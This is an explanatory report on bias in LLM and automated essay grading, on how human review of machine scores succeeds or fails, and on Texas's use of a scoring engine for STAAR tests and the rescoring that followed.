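Writing style mostly did not affect the models' grades in maths and programming. Of the 12 combinations of model, subject and style change outside essay writing, only one showed a statistically significant penalty, 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths. A model can check whether x = 4 however the pupil phrases it, but it has no fixed answer to check an argument against.

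Researchers wrote all these answers, and real pupils don't write that way. Turning a formal essay into slang may also weaken its argument, which would make a lower score partly fair. Still, the instruction to ignore style didn't remove the penalty, so a teacher who adds such a line to a prompt can't assume it works.

Studies have found that LLMs prefer standard English to dialect, but there is very little evidence about how they grade dialect speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on text in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. All six preferred to continue it in standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in reward models, the programs that rate an LLM's answers during training. A model with this preference might well give a dialect essay a lower mark, but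 neither study tested grading.

Research on grading hasn't filled the gap. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of how LLMs assess second-language learners, found nine studies that compared groups of learners. None compared dialects, and the median group had only 34 people.

A lower mark for dialect may be fair in a test of standard written English, but not in a test of historical knowledge.

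There is even less evidence on dyslexia. PERSUADE records whether a pupil has an identified disability but not which one, so the modest average in Kwako and Ormerod's table could hide a severe penalty for dyslexic pupils. The closest evidence comes from experiments with added spelling errors, but the engine that Walsh and Ivan tested wasn't supposed to judge spelling. They also used random typing errors, whereas a dyslexic child may write a word as it sounds or substitute another real word. An exam body that wants to know how its engine treats dyslexic pupils will have to test it on essays those pupils have written.

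### Racial and ethnic groups

The best-known study of race and LLM grading is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays from the PERSUADE corpus, written by pupils in grades 8 to 12, without giving it the pupils' race. The Hechinger Report published the results. GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from human markers. On average, it scored White, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower than human markers did, and Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower.

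The researchers couldn't explain the extra penalty. One possible cause is that GPT-4o awarded only three sixes, the top mark, while human markers awarded 732. Asian American pupils had the highest average human score, 4.3, so a marker that avoided the top of the scale would tend to lower their scores more. To test this, researchers would need to compare pupils from different groups who had the same human score.

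Older engines erred in the other direction. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that ETS's e-rater tended to give TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human graders did, perhaps because some test-takers had memorised well-built paragraphs that didn't answer the question. An experimental engine from 2021 also favoured Asian American pupils. A school therefore can't assume a new system will have the same bias as the last one.

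Later studies seem to show less bias. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared eight LLMs that had received example essays with scores. Seven had similar errors for Asian and non-Asian writers on most types of essay, with differences of up to 5% on commentaries and suggestions. The study didn't examine schoolchildren separately. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* found minimal demographic bias overall, although ChatGPT gave Black pupils moderately lower scores than Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. That gap alone doesn't show an error, because human markers in the ETS study had also given Asian American pupils the highest scores.

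Kwako and Ormerod, Yang and colleagues, and the ETS team all used PERSUADE essays, so their results aren't independent. Even the studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly tested models released in 2024, so they can't show how the models teachers use now treat different groups.

### The same essay from a different pupil

In all the studies so far, the machine received only the writing. Teachers may also tell an LLM about the pupil, hoping for more suitable comments. In an early test described in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing with different descriptions of an eighth-grader. The scores changed with the pupil's race, social class and type of school.

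In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) examined written feedback instead of scores. They asked four LLMs, including GPT-4o, to comment as a middle-school English teacher on each of 600 persuasive eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino", and looked for words that became more or less common in the feedback.

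| Description of the pupil | Words that became more common | Words that became less common |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | grammar terms, "correct", "mistake" | "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" |
| Has a learning disability | "try", "easier", "shorter" | "analysis", "reasoning", "specific" |
| Black | "powerful", "experience", "systemic" | "evidence", "unclear", "grammar" |
| Hispanic | "cultural", "family", "English" | "evidence", "claim", "reasoning" |
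| Female | "love", "empathy", "feel" | "specific", "data", "detail" |

*The comparison is with no description for the first two rows, with a White pupil for the next two and with a male pupil for the last. Selected from Tan and colleagues' lists.*

Feedback for pupils described as Hispanic resembled the feedback for English learners, although the essays were the same and the descriptions did not mention language. One comment told a pupil described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Pupils described as Black got more praise and less criticism of their evidence, which may feel kinder but gives them less to work on.

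The 20 words most distinctive of feedback to English learners rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of that feedback, excluding very common words and words from the essay topic. The 20 most distinctive words for Black pupils rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had chosen these words for being more common in that feedback, so the kinds of words are better evidence than the percentages. The researchers didn't measure whether pupils learned less from the comments, and a teacher might reasonably want more grammar help for a child who is new to English.

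Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than descriptions of the pupil. The simplest precaution is therefore to give the LLM the essay and the rubric but no information about the pupil. If a child needs a particular kind of help, the teacher can ask for it without naming the group the child belongs to.

The same problem can affect what a pupil studies. Jadhav and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which nine LLMs changed the difficulty and framing of their explanations according to the pupil's background. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), which covers science and maths explanations for Indian and American students, reports small differences by race. Small adjustments at every step could still add up to a large difference between two children over a year.

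### Teachers' bias and automatic rules

Teachers who assess pupils in place of a biased machine are often biased too. Tan and colleagues review research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised pupils from minorities and withheld substantial criticism, in some cases for fear of seeming racist. Other studies found that teachers had lower expectations of English learners and pupils with learning disabilities. The LLMs' feedback has much the same faults, as might be expected of models trained on human writing.

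Bias affects teachers' grades as well. In a 2020 experiment, the education researcher David Quinn asked about 1,500 US teachers to judge a second-grader's story. The child's brother was called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other. Teachers were about 5 percentage points less likely to rate the story at grade level when the name suggested a Black author. When they used a rubric with clear criteria, the difference disappeared.

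Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which an automated writing system reproduced human markers' bias against English learners but added none of its own. Replacing the markers with the system would therefore have left those children no better or worse off.

An automatic rule can do better than people when adults overlook certain children. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district where teachers and parents had nominated pupils for the gifted programme. From 2005 the district gave every second-grader a short screening test and sent the high scorers for a full assessment. The entry standard stayed the same, but the programme admitted many more Black, Hispanic and low-income children who could have qualified before if someone had nominated them.

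A 2023 Texas law takes a similar approach to maths. Pupils who score in the top 40% on the fifth-grade state test automatically enter advanced maths in sixth grade unless their parents opt out. Such a rule protects a high-scoring child whose teacher underestimates her, but it doesn't help a child like Leah, whose score is too low because she missed lessons. If a test under-scores English learners, the rule will also leave some of them out every year.

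## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

The economist Rigissa Megalokonomou remarks in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that people who worry about automated decisions usually hear that a human will check the AI's work. This helps a child whose essay got an unfairly low mark only if somebody reads the essay, notices the mistake and changes the score. Schools and exam bodies organise the checking in very different ways, some of which make mistakes much easier to notice than others.

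### Five ways to divide the marking

| Arrangement | Essays that people read, out of 100,000 | Does the person see the machine's score first? |
|---|---|---|
| A person marks and the machine checks | 100,000, plus second readings | No |
| A person and the machine mark separately | 100,000, plus second readings | No |
| The machine marks and routes uncertain answers to a person | As many as the exam body pays for | Depends on the design |
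| A teacher approves a suggested grade | 100,000, often quickly | Yes |
| A person looks only after a complaint | About 1,000 | Depends on the design |

*The last row assumes that pupils appeal about as often as they do in Estonia.*

The most cautious arrangement leaves the marking to people and uses the machine to look for their mistakes. An examiner and the machine both score every essay, and if their scores differ widely, the essay goes to another examiner. Repeated gaps can also reveal an examiner who needs retraining. Supporters point out that human markers are unreliable. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025), a university study, cites research on teachers' racial and gender biases and on marks that differ before and after lunch, and proposes using AI to find such inconsistencies. Karjus and colleagues report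 that even with Estonia's double marking, 51% of the 69 appeals against upper secondary essay scores in 2023 led to a higher score.

Using AI to check human marking also keeps markers in practice. Many of England's examiners are teachers who mark for part of the year and take what they learn back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that if software replaced them, schools could lose this expertise and exam bodies would be vulnerable if the software failed during marking. Training courses could provide some of the same expertise, but they might lose priority and funding once exam bodies no longer needed teachers as examiners. Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the only marker, and it particularly supports research into using AI to check human marking. The drawback is that people still have to read everything, so the exam body pays for the software as well as the markers.

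A machine saves more labour when it replaces one of two human markers. Estonia's double marking took about 16,000 readings in 2024, including the third readings that settled disagreements. If a machine had been one of the two markers and the share of third readings had stayed the same, people would have done about 8,300.

The examiner doesn't see the machine's score, so it can't sway her. This method works only if people and machines make different mistakes. If each misgraded 5% of 100,000 essays for unrelated reasons, both would misgrade the same essay only about 250 times. But if both give too much credit for polished phrasing, they will agree on the wrong score, and nobody will check the essay again.

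Averaging the two scores also carries half of any machine bias into the final score. GPT-4.1 scored Estonian twelfth-graders an average of 4.7 points out of 27 too high. As one of two equally weighted markers, it would have raised final scores by more than 2 points on average, often without a gap between the two scores wide enough to attract attention.

Routing cuts the work much further. The machine scores everything, and people mark only some answers, usually those it is least sure of, as in Texas's state tests. Supporters argue that pupils get their results sooner and examiners spend their time where it does most good. Research on radiologists supports dividing work this way. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, partly because they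 gave the predictions too little weight. The paper concludes that, unless people can unlearn such habits, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the machine than to a person with the machine's help.

Williamson's main concern about routing some essays to human markers is fairness. People and machines apply slightly different standards, so two equally good essays could get different scores because only one went to a person. Exam bodies would also have to check whether the software sends some groups of pupils to human markers more often than others.

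In classrooms, a teacher usually approves or changes the suggested grade, as Leah's English teacher does. Supporters say this speeds up routine work and leaves the decision with someone who knows the pupil. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot in which 20 schoolteachers valued the AI's comments even when they doubted its scores, and didn't treat its output as final.

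The strongest evidence that approval can help comes from a randomised trial with 354 university students, described in the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026). Teaching assistants, who at American universities are often students themselves, could keep, edit or discard an AI's suggested comments on essays. Students who got these comments revised their essays better than students who got comments from people alone. The difference was about the same as moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

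The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met the marking criteria, and corrected the other 12%. The university presents the corrections as evidence that human oversight matters. The corrections show that the assistants were paying attention, but not how many of the accepted judgements were wrong. The trial also tested comments, which students can ignore, rather than grades. Williamson expects no saving in high-stakes exams if a person properly reviews every machine score.

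Reviewing scores only after a complaint is the cheapest option, and pupils get their results at once. Families are also motivated to check the scores, and pupils know what they meant to write. But few families appeal. At Estonia's 2024 rates, 100,000 essays would produce about 1,250 appeals and 750 corrections, however many scores were wrong.

### How many errors routing leaves behind

This example is illustrative. An engine scores 100,000 essays and gets 5,000 wrong. The exam body can afford to review a quarter of the essays, and its reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. The number of errors left is:

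errors left = all errors × (1 − share that reach a reviewer × share that reviewers correct)

| Essays reviewed | Errors reviewers see | Errors they correct | Errors they miss | Errors nobody sees | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 chosen by routing, which finds 60% of the errors | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| 25,000 chosen at random | 1,250 | 1,000 | 250 | 3,750 | 4,000 |
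| All 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

At five minutes an essay, reviewing 25,000 essays takes about 2,080 hours. Reviewers spend 52 minutes for each score they correct when routing selects the essays, and just over two hours when the essays are selected at random.

Good routing can't make up for careless reviewing. If the reviewers corrected only 40% of the errors they saw, routing would leave 3,800 errors, nearly as many as if careful reviewers had checked a random selection. Reviewers can also introduce errors. The routed pile contains 22,000 correct scores, and if reviewers wrongly changed 2% of them, they would add 440 errors.

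Routing works better than choosing essays at random only because the routed essays contain a higher share of wrong scores. In the example, 12% of the routed scores are wrong, compared with 2.7% of the others. The exam body routes essays with low confidence values, so this depends on low confidence being linked to wrong scores. If an update to the engine broke that link, about 5% of the scores in each group would be wrong, and the number of errors left after review would rise from 2,600 to 4,000. The reviewers would still get 25,000 essays and might notice only that they were finding fewer mistakes, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

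If the exam body sets a fixed limit, such as reviewing every answer with a confidence value below 0.80, the values must also be accurate. An engine might assign 0.90 to a type of essay it scores correctly only 70% of the time, and none of those essays would reach a human reviewer. According to Williamson, confidence measures from current AI models don't necessarily match the models' real accuracy, and making them match is harder than it was with earlier methods.

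The errors that routing misses may also affect some children more than others. If an engine has learned to take a point off essays with certain features of second-language writing, it may do so consistently and with high confidence. The obvious safeguard is to check a random sample of the unrouted essays. In the example, a sample of 1,000 from the 75,000 unreviewed essays would contain about 27 errors, enough for the exam body to estimate roughly how many it was missing.

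If a reviewer found a bad score, the exam body would have to decide what to do about the machine's other scores. Williamson asks whether one bad score that nobody can explain should lead to people re-marking every answer. If somebody can explain it, people could re-mark only the affected answers, but then some pupils would have been marked by a person and the others by the machine.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

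When a prompted LLM gives the same essay a similar score several times, that consistency is not a reliable substitute for a confidence value. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested LLMs on public collections of essays, found that averaging repeated scores made the result more stable but no more accurate. Two models whose scores matched human scores equally well still differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A model that consistently scores too low could give Leah's essay a 3 ten times in a row when it deserved a 4.

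Yeadon and colleagues had five LLMs mark physics answers and took the average mark as the result. They then calculated what would have happened if people had re-marked the answers on which the models differed most.

For GCSE, A-level and textbook questions, using disagreement to choose which answers people should review worked very well. The 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error. The average error was 12.7% of the available marks across all the answers, but 6.5% across the 80% left to the machines. Even sending people 5% of the answers would have covered 19% of the error.

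For essays, choosing scripts for human review by how much the models disagreed was worse than choosing at random. The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was −0.28, compared with 0.85 for the structured questions, so the models' average mark tended to be closer to correct on the essays they disagreed about most. The exact figure means little, because there were only 55 scripts and the human markers barely agreed with each other.

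The researchers explain that disagreement between models is informative when a question has one right answer, because at least one model must then be wrong. When several marks are defensible, models can differ without any being wrong. Disagreement was also of limited use for marking students' graphs of physics data. Human markers agreed well about the graphs, but using model disagreement to select graphs for human review was no better than choosing at random, because most of the remaining errors were small differences between neighbouring marks.

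These calculations assume that people correct every error in the work they receive. An older AI model wrote the structured answers, and the essays were university work, so results could differ for a school exam. Still, routing that finds 60% of the errors, as in the illustrative example, looks much more plausible for short physics questions than for essays.

Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. When they marked the school and textbook questions without a model solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that had a human mark of zero, and gave zero to nine answers that had full human marks. In one unanimous error, the models rejected an answer of 9.361 yards where the textbook gave 9.4. Ordering answers for human review by how much the models disagreed would have put these last.

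### When teachers see the machine's score first

A reviewer who sees an automated score before forming her own view may give a score too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If Leah's teacher would have given the essay a 5 but first sees the LLM's 3, she may settle on a 4 and believe she has corrected the LLM's mistake.

The most direct evidence from schoolteachers comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise with a plainly wrong grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the pupil's five answers correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the grade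 they thought the work deserved.

| Planted grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 |

*Figures from Goulas and colleagues.*

A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been 3 points off. On average, the teachers removed about half of the error when the grade was too low and less than half when it was too high, even though the list left them little marking to do. If the reviewers in the illustrative example corrected only half of the errors they saw, routing would leave 3,500 wrong scores instead of 2,600.

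The AI label made a clear difference only when the grade was too low. The averages differed by 0.2 points, or by 0.3 points after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The adjusted difference is 22% of the distance under the "colleague" label. Mistakes in this direction are worse for pupils, because they lose marks when a teacher lets a low grade stand.

Teachers can evidently be sceptical of machine grading and still leave too much of a machine's error in place. When asked how willing they were to let AI grade, on a scale from −5 to 5, these teachers gave an average answer of about −1. Many of those who added comments worried that AI would ignore a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or home life.

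The reason is less clear. The paper attributes most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and close to zero among those who were older, had no postgraduate degree or felt less confident. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but a school shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

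Each teacher graded one invented case in an online survey, so the grades affected no real pupil. The experiment can compare the effect of a machine's suggested grade with that of a colleague's. But because every teacher saw a suggestion, it can't show how far either moved teachers from the grade they would have given unaided.

Studies outside education suggest that whether people defer to an AI depends partly on when they see its suggestion and how much work it takes to correct it. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took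 extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

### Do explanations help reviewers?

An explanation could help a reviewer see that a score is based on a misreading, but it could also make a bad score more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested the effect of explanations on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

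The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. If the same percentages applied to 100,000 decisions and the AI was right in 95% of them, explanations would lead to about 4,100 more correct decisions where the AI was right and 230 fewer where it was wrong. Average accuracy would rise, but people would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is the purpose of human review. The benefit might also be smaller in grading. The medical students gained because they had been rejecting some good advice, whereas a teacher who already accepts nearly every suggested grade has little to gain.

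These were students making medical decisions, so the figures may not apply to experienced teachers marking essays. But in the Columbia research, seeing an LLM's explanation before forming their own view made physicians defer particularly strongly. It is probably safer to show reviewers the explanation after they have chosen a score, when they can use it to look for something they missed.

Trials with schoolteachers should give better answers. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan to recruit about 1,500 teachers and divide them into three groups. One would grade without help, another would see a suggested grade, and the third would see the same grade with a one-sentence reason and some context. Some suggestions would be wrong. The design includes the unaided group that the earlier Greek experiment lacked, and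 would test whether explanations help teachers accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, gives no results.

A larger registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, plans to recruit 3,000 teachers. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot and a third with a specially trained assistant. Half of the assistants would be "fair" and half "harsh", so the trial may show whether a harsh assistant makes teachers harsher.

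### What effective review requires

Reviewers need enough time to read the work. A teacher who spends ten minutes on each of 30 essays needs five hours. If her school expects software to cut this to one hour, she has two minutes for each essay, and reading a 300-word essay takes more than half of that. That leaves her time to check that a score looks plausible, but not to weigh the argument against the marking criteria.

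The software should make changing a grade as easy as approving it. If a teacher can approve a grade with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, she will probably make fewer changes. The software could ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases.

A reviewer with the authority to change a score must also know that she is responsible for it. Williamson argues that exam bodies must make clear who is accountable for the final mark, and which of the two, person or machine, is checking the other. It is still unclear whether experts are providing human review when they monitor an engine's statistics without reading any essays.

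Reviewers can also have less authority in practice than on paper. A teacher may be free to change any grade but have to defend each change to the person who bought the software. Williamson suggests bringing in a second marker when a reviewer disagrees with the machine's grade in a high-stakes exam. The reviewer would then not have to defend the change alone.

The simplest way to get an independent first judgement is to hide the machine's score until the reviewer has entered her own. This removes much of the time saving, because she then has to mark the essay properly. A school that doesn't have time to do this for every essay could do it for five in each class, chosen at random. The teacher would learn how her marks differ from the machine's, and whether they move closer to the machine's when she can see its score.

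A warning is easier to provide but probably less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with a medical classification task, 93% of participants who were warned later reported noticing AI errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't. These figures rely on participants' memories, and noticing that a system makes errors is easier than catching a particular one.

Reviewers should also record the machine's score, their own first score, the final score and the reason for any change. The number of changes alone is hard to interpret. If reviewers change 2% of the scores, the machine may be very accurate or the reviewers may be approving almost everything. To find out which, an exam body could slip 100 essays with scores it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' work, as the Greek researchers did with their exercise. If reviewers correct only 40 of them, the exam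 body shouldn't assume the 80% correction rate in the illustrative example.

Recording why reviewers change scores can also help pupils whose essays nobody reviewed. If reviewers keep raising the scores of essays with dialect grammar, the engine has probably made the same mistake on similar essays that no reviewer saw. The exam body can then find those essays and re-mark them. Without a record, reviewers correct individual scores but nobody sees the pattern.

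Records also go out of date when the software changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading a model could shift its scores by up to 13% of the scale. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after each change caught four of five such shifts. A school could run this check in an afternoon if somebody had kept the essays and knew that the model had changed.

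## What happened when exam systems let machines or formulas set grades?

Since December 2023, a scoring engine has marked most of the written answers in Texas's state tests. People have re-marked tens of thousands of those tests at school districts' request, which makes Texas a large real-world trial of human review after a complaint. Massachusetts discovered about 1,400 wrong machine scores in 2025. England and the International Baccalaureate had bigger failures in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams and both used statistical formulas, not AI, to set grades.

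### Why Texas brought in an engine

Texas redesigned its STAAR tests in 2023, after the legislature capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the new tests had six to seven times as many questions with written answers. The state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, but expected to need fewer than 2,000 with an automated scoring engine.

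*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a Fifteenth Court of Appeals opinion in a lawsuit over the tests, reports about 15.8 million written answers in 2024. State law gave the Texas Education Agency 21 days to return the results, and the agency estimated that marking everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

The first results, in December 2023, caused alarm because zeros on written answers rose across the state. The superintendent of Lewisville's schools told The Texas Tribune that her district had seen a "drastic increase". The agency gave two other explanations. Most pupils who take the December tests are retaking them after a low score, and the marking rules had changed. A year earlier, only a blank answer got a zero, but now an answer with no structure or evidence could get one too.

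The first explanation doesn't work for Lewisville, where many pupils were taking the test for the first time, but the second might. The state changed the marking rules and the marker in the same year, so the number of zeros can't show which change was responsible.

Fixed rules produce some of the zeros. In spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency, the engine automatically gave zero to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the question or reading passage. Together with rules for blank answers, refusals and answers in Spanish, these rules covered about 10% of the 3.2 million essays, and almost 16% in third grade. No person checked these scores. Most were presumably correct, but a child who had quoted too much of the passage would have needed somebody to ask for a rescore.

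### Rescoring requests from 2024 to 2026

A district pays $50 for a rescore that doesn't improve the score, according to the Texas Education Agency's district manual, *Reporting Events*. The fee existed before the automated scoring engine. At a school board meeting covered by the San Antonio Report, a district official said she thought the state charged the fee so that districts wouldn't send every test back.

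Texas schools' requests to have STAAR tests rescored tripled in one year, according to Menchaca (2026) in a Texas Tribune story that the San Antonio station KSAT also published.

| Spring tests | Requests (reading tests) | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | no figure | no figure |
| 2025 | 21,620 | about 6,200 by late July | about 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | about 21% |

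*The 2026 share assumes that every increase came from a request.*

The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports the 2025 increases but also casts doubt on the 2024 figure. Dallas alone asked the state to review more than 4,600 answers in 2024, while the state counted 2,758 requests. The two figures may count different things, since one test contains several written answers, but the growth since 2024 could be smaller than it looks.

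More requests don't necessarily mean more errors. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had heard about the process from each other and from the press. The falling share of successful requests supports this explanation, because districts that send in more tests probably include more doubtful cases. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin instead saw the increase as a sign that teachers who read their pupils' essays increasingly disagree with the scores, and both explanations could be right.

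### Do the rescores show that the engine is worse than people?

Of the scores raised in 2026, computers had given 58% and people 42%. The engine alone scores roughly three-quarters of all answers, so human scores were raised at about twice the rate of machine scores. The published totals don't include the number of requests that challenged a machine's score, so they don't show whether human scores were more likely to be wrong. The table shows what the success rates would be for three invented divisions of the 64,489 requests between machine and human scores.

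| Share of requests about machine scores | Machine scores that went up | Human scores that went up |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

The human markers look much worse in the first row, and the engine looks much worse in the last. Even with the real division, we couldn't work out either error rate or tell which is higher, because people mark the answers that the engine scores with the least confidence, which are often the hardest to score, and districts choose which tests to challenge.

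The agency also does not allow a rescore to lower a score, according to the Longview News-Journal, so a pupil keeps the original score even if a human marker thinks the essay deserved less. This protects families who request a rescore, but it means that ordinary disagreement between markers will produce some increases and no decreases.

The Texas Education Agency's report on spring 2024 gives a rough idea of how often an automated scoring engine disagrees with human markers. People marked a random tenth of the answers without seeing the engine's scores. On the 0-to-6 scale for an essay's ideas, the engine matched the final human score on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade level, and was at least two points off on 7% to 13%. Its average scores were very close to the human ones, so it scored too high about as often as too low.

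If people had re-marked all those essays and could only raise scores, between a fifth and a quarter would have gained points for ideas. The overall success rates of 28% in 2025 and 21% in 2026 are therefore close to what an engine with no general bias would produce. Human marking would also lead to many increases, because two people marking the same essay gave it the same score for ideas, on a scale of 0 to 3, only 60% to 69% of the time.

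The third-grade results from 2025 are much harder to explain this way. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a 10-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Districts chose which third-grade tests to submit, but they did the same for other grades.

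In a letter about rescores to the superintendent of Alpine's schools, an agency official blamed the scoring scale and the variability of judging writing. That reasonably explains the statewide rate, but not why one grade did so much worse than the others. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* quotes the assessment specialist Scott Marion asking whether the Texas engine was trained on writing from a diverse enough group of pupils.

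Another odd result came in 2026, when no third-grader in Texas got full marks for the essay, according to ATPE's *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, a report by a teachers' association. The task may have been too hard for eight- and nine-year-olds. A table of rescores by grade level, showing whether a person or the engine gave the first score, would help to tell a hard question from bad marking.

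### Automatic rescores near the cut-offs

STAAR has four performance levels, and a single point can decide which one a pupil reaches. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8*, a 2025 law that will also replace STAAR, requires the state to rescore a pupil's writing free of charge if one more point would move the pupil up a level. The requirement begins in the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency started rescoring with the December 2025 tests, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. For that first round, districts received a report comparing the old and new essay scores (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

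Pupils near a cut-off now get a second reading even if their school can't afford to request one. Some districts told Menchaca that this freed money for other requests. One district requested rescoring for pupils two points below the next level, because the state had already rescored those one point below.

The published total of 13,300 increases probably leaves out these automatic rescores, in which case the state changed more than 13,300 scores. In Northside, a large San Antonio district, the automatic process affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT. If it reached even a tenth of the state's 3.2 million reading tests, or 320,000, a total of 13,300 increases would mean that only about 4% of the rescored tests went up.

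The new policy also raises results. Suppose 1,000 pupils are one point below the pass mark and another 1,000 are exactly on it, and that a second marker would raise a fifth of the scores and lower a fifth. The automatic rescore lifts 200 pupils to a pass, while the 200 on the pass mark who would have dropped below it keep their pass because nobody rereads their essays. The pass rate in this group rises by 10 percentage points without any improvement in the pupils' writing. A state can reasonably prefer mistaken passes to mistaken failures, but comparisons of results from before and after December 2025 have to allow for this effect.

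### Schools decide which scores to challenge

Parents can ask for a rescore, but the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas told the Longview News-Journal that few families at his school would risk $50. Most have low incomes, so their children depend on the district to take that risk. If every score increase in 2026 came from a rescore request, districts paid roughly $2.6 million for about 51,000 unsuccessful requests.

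Districts have their own reasons to request rescoring. Texas grades every school from A to F, largely on these tests, and can replace the elected board of a district whose schools keep failing. According to Menchaca, Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring in 2026, and 34% of them received higher scores. Together with the automatic rescores, these increases helped five Dallas schools get a better grade. North East, a San Antonio district, submitted none after deciding that rescoring wouldn't benefit pupils' scores or school ratings.

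Northside told KSAT that it had used a model to find schools where further rescores might be worthwhile. It then sent in 60 tests from one school, and three pupils moved up a level. This is a sensible use of public money, but it means that two pupils with equally wrong scores can have different chances of a correction, depending on how close their schools are to a better rating.

### The state's defence

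A spokesman for the agency told Menchaca that human experts drive the scoring, that the state uses human judgement where it matters most, and that the engine delivers results sooner. Officials also say that fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests changed. Most of the answers counted never had a second reading, so that figure isn't an error rate and would be just as low if thousands of wrong scores had gone unchallenged.

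The strongest public support for the engine came in the districts' lawsuit. Five districts, later joined by 28 more, sued to stop the state from publishing its 2024 school ratings, partly because they doubted the machine scores. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case on 3 July 2025. Two assessment experts, Andrew Ho of Harvard and James Pellegrino, had defended the validity of automated scoring, and the districts had brought no expert to contradict them. Both men sit on the committee that advises Texas on its tests, so they already had ties to the testing system, although the court held that the committee was independent of the agency.

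The court also considered the high success rate of Dallas-style requests, reasoning that a rescore can show whether a machine and a person agreed but not which of them was right. That is true of a one-point difference on one essay, but it is less persuasive when most of the tests from one grade change in the same direction, often by several points.

The judges ruled that the commissioner of education was immune from the suit because he had followed the law, which leaves the judgement about validity to the expert committee. They did not test the engine. The districts had asked for data on rescoring requests and essay scores, including breakdowns by school and pupil group, which might have shown whether the problems were concentrated in any of them. The majority thought the request was too broad, but a partly dissenting judge would have let the districts seek more evidence first.

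### A larger correction that didn't involve the engine

In September 2026, Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils, roughly twice as many as had gained from the rescores. The Texas Tribune reported that the engine had scored none of the answers involved. These answers were very short, such as a number, a word or a phrase. The original scoring rules had missed some that deserved credit. An agency spokesman gave the example of a pupil who types "ferst" when the answer is "first".

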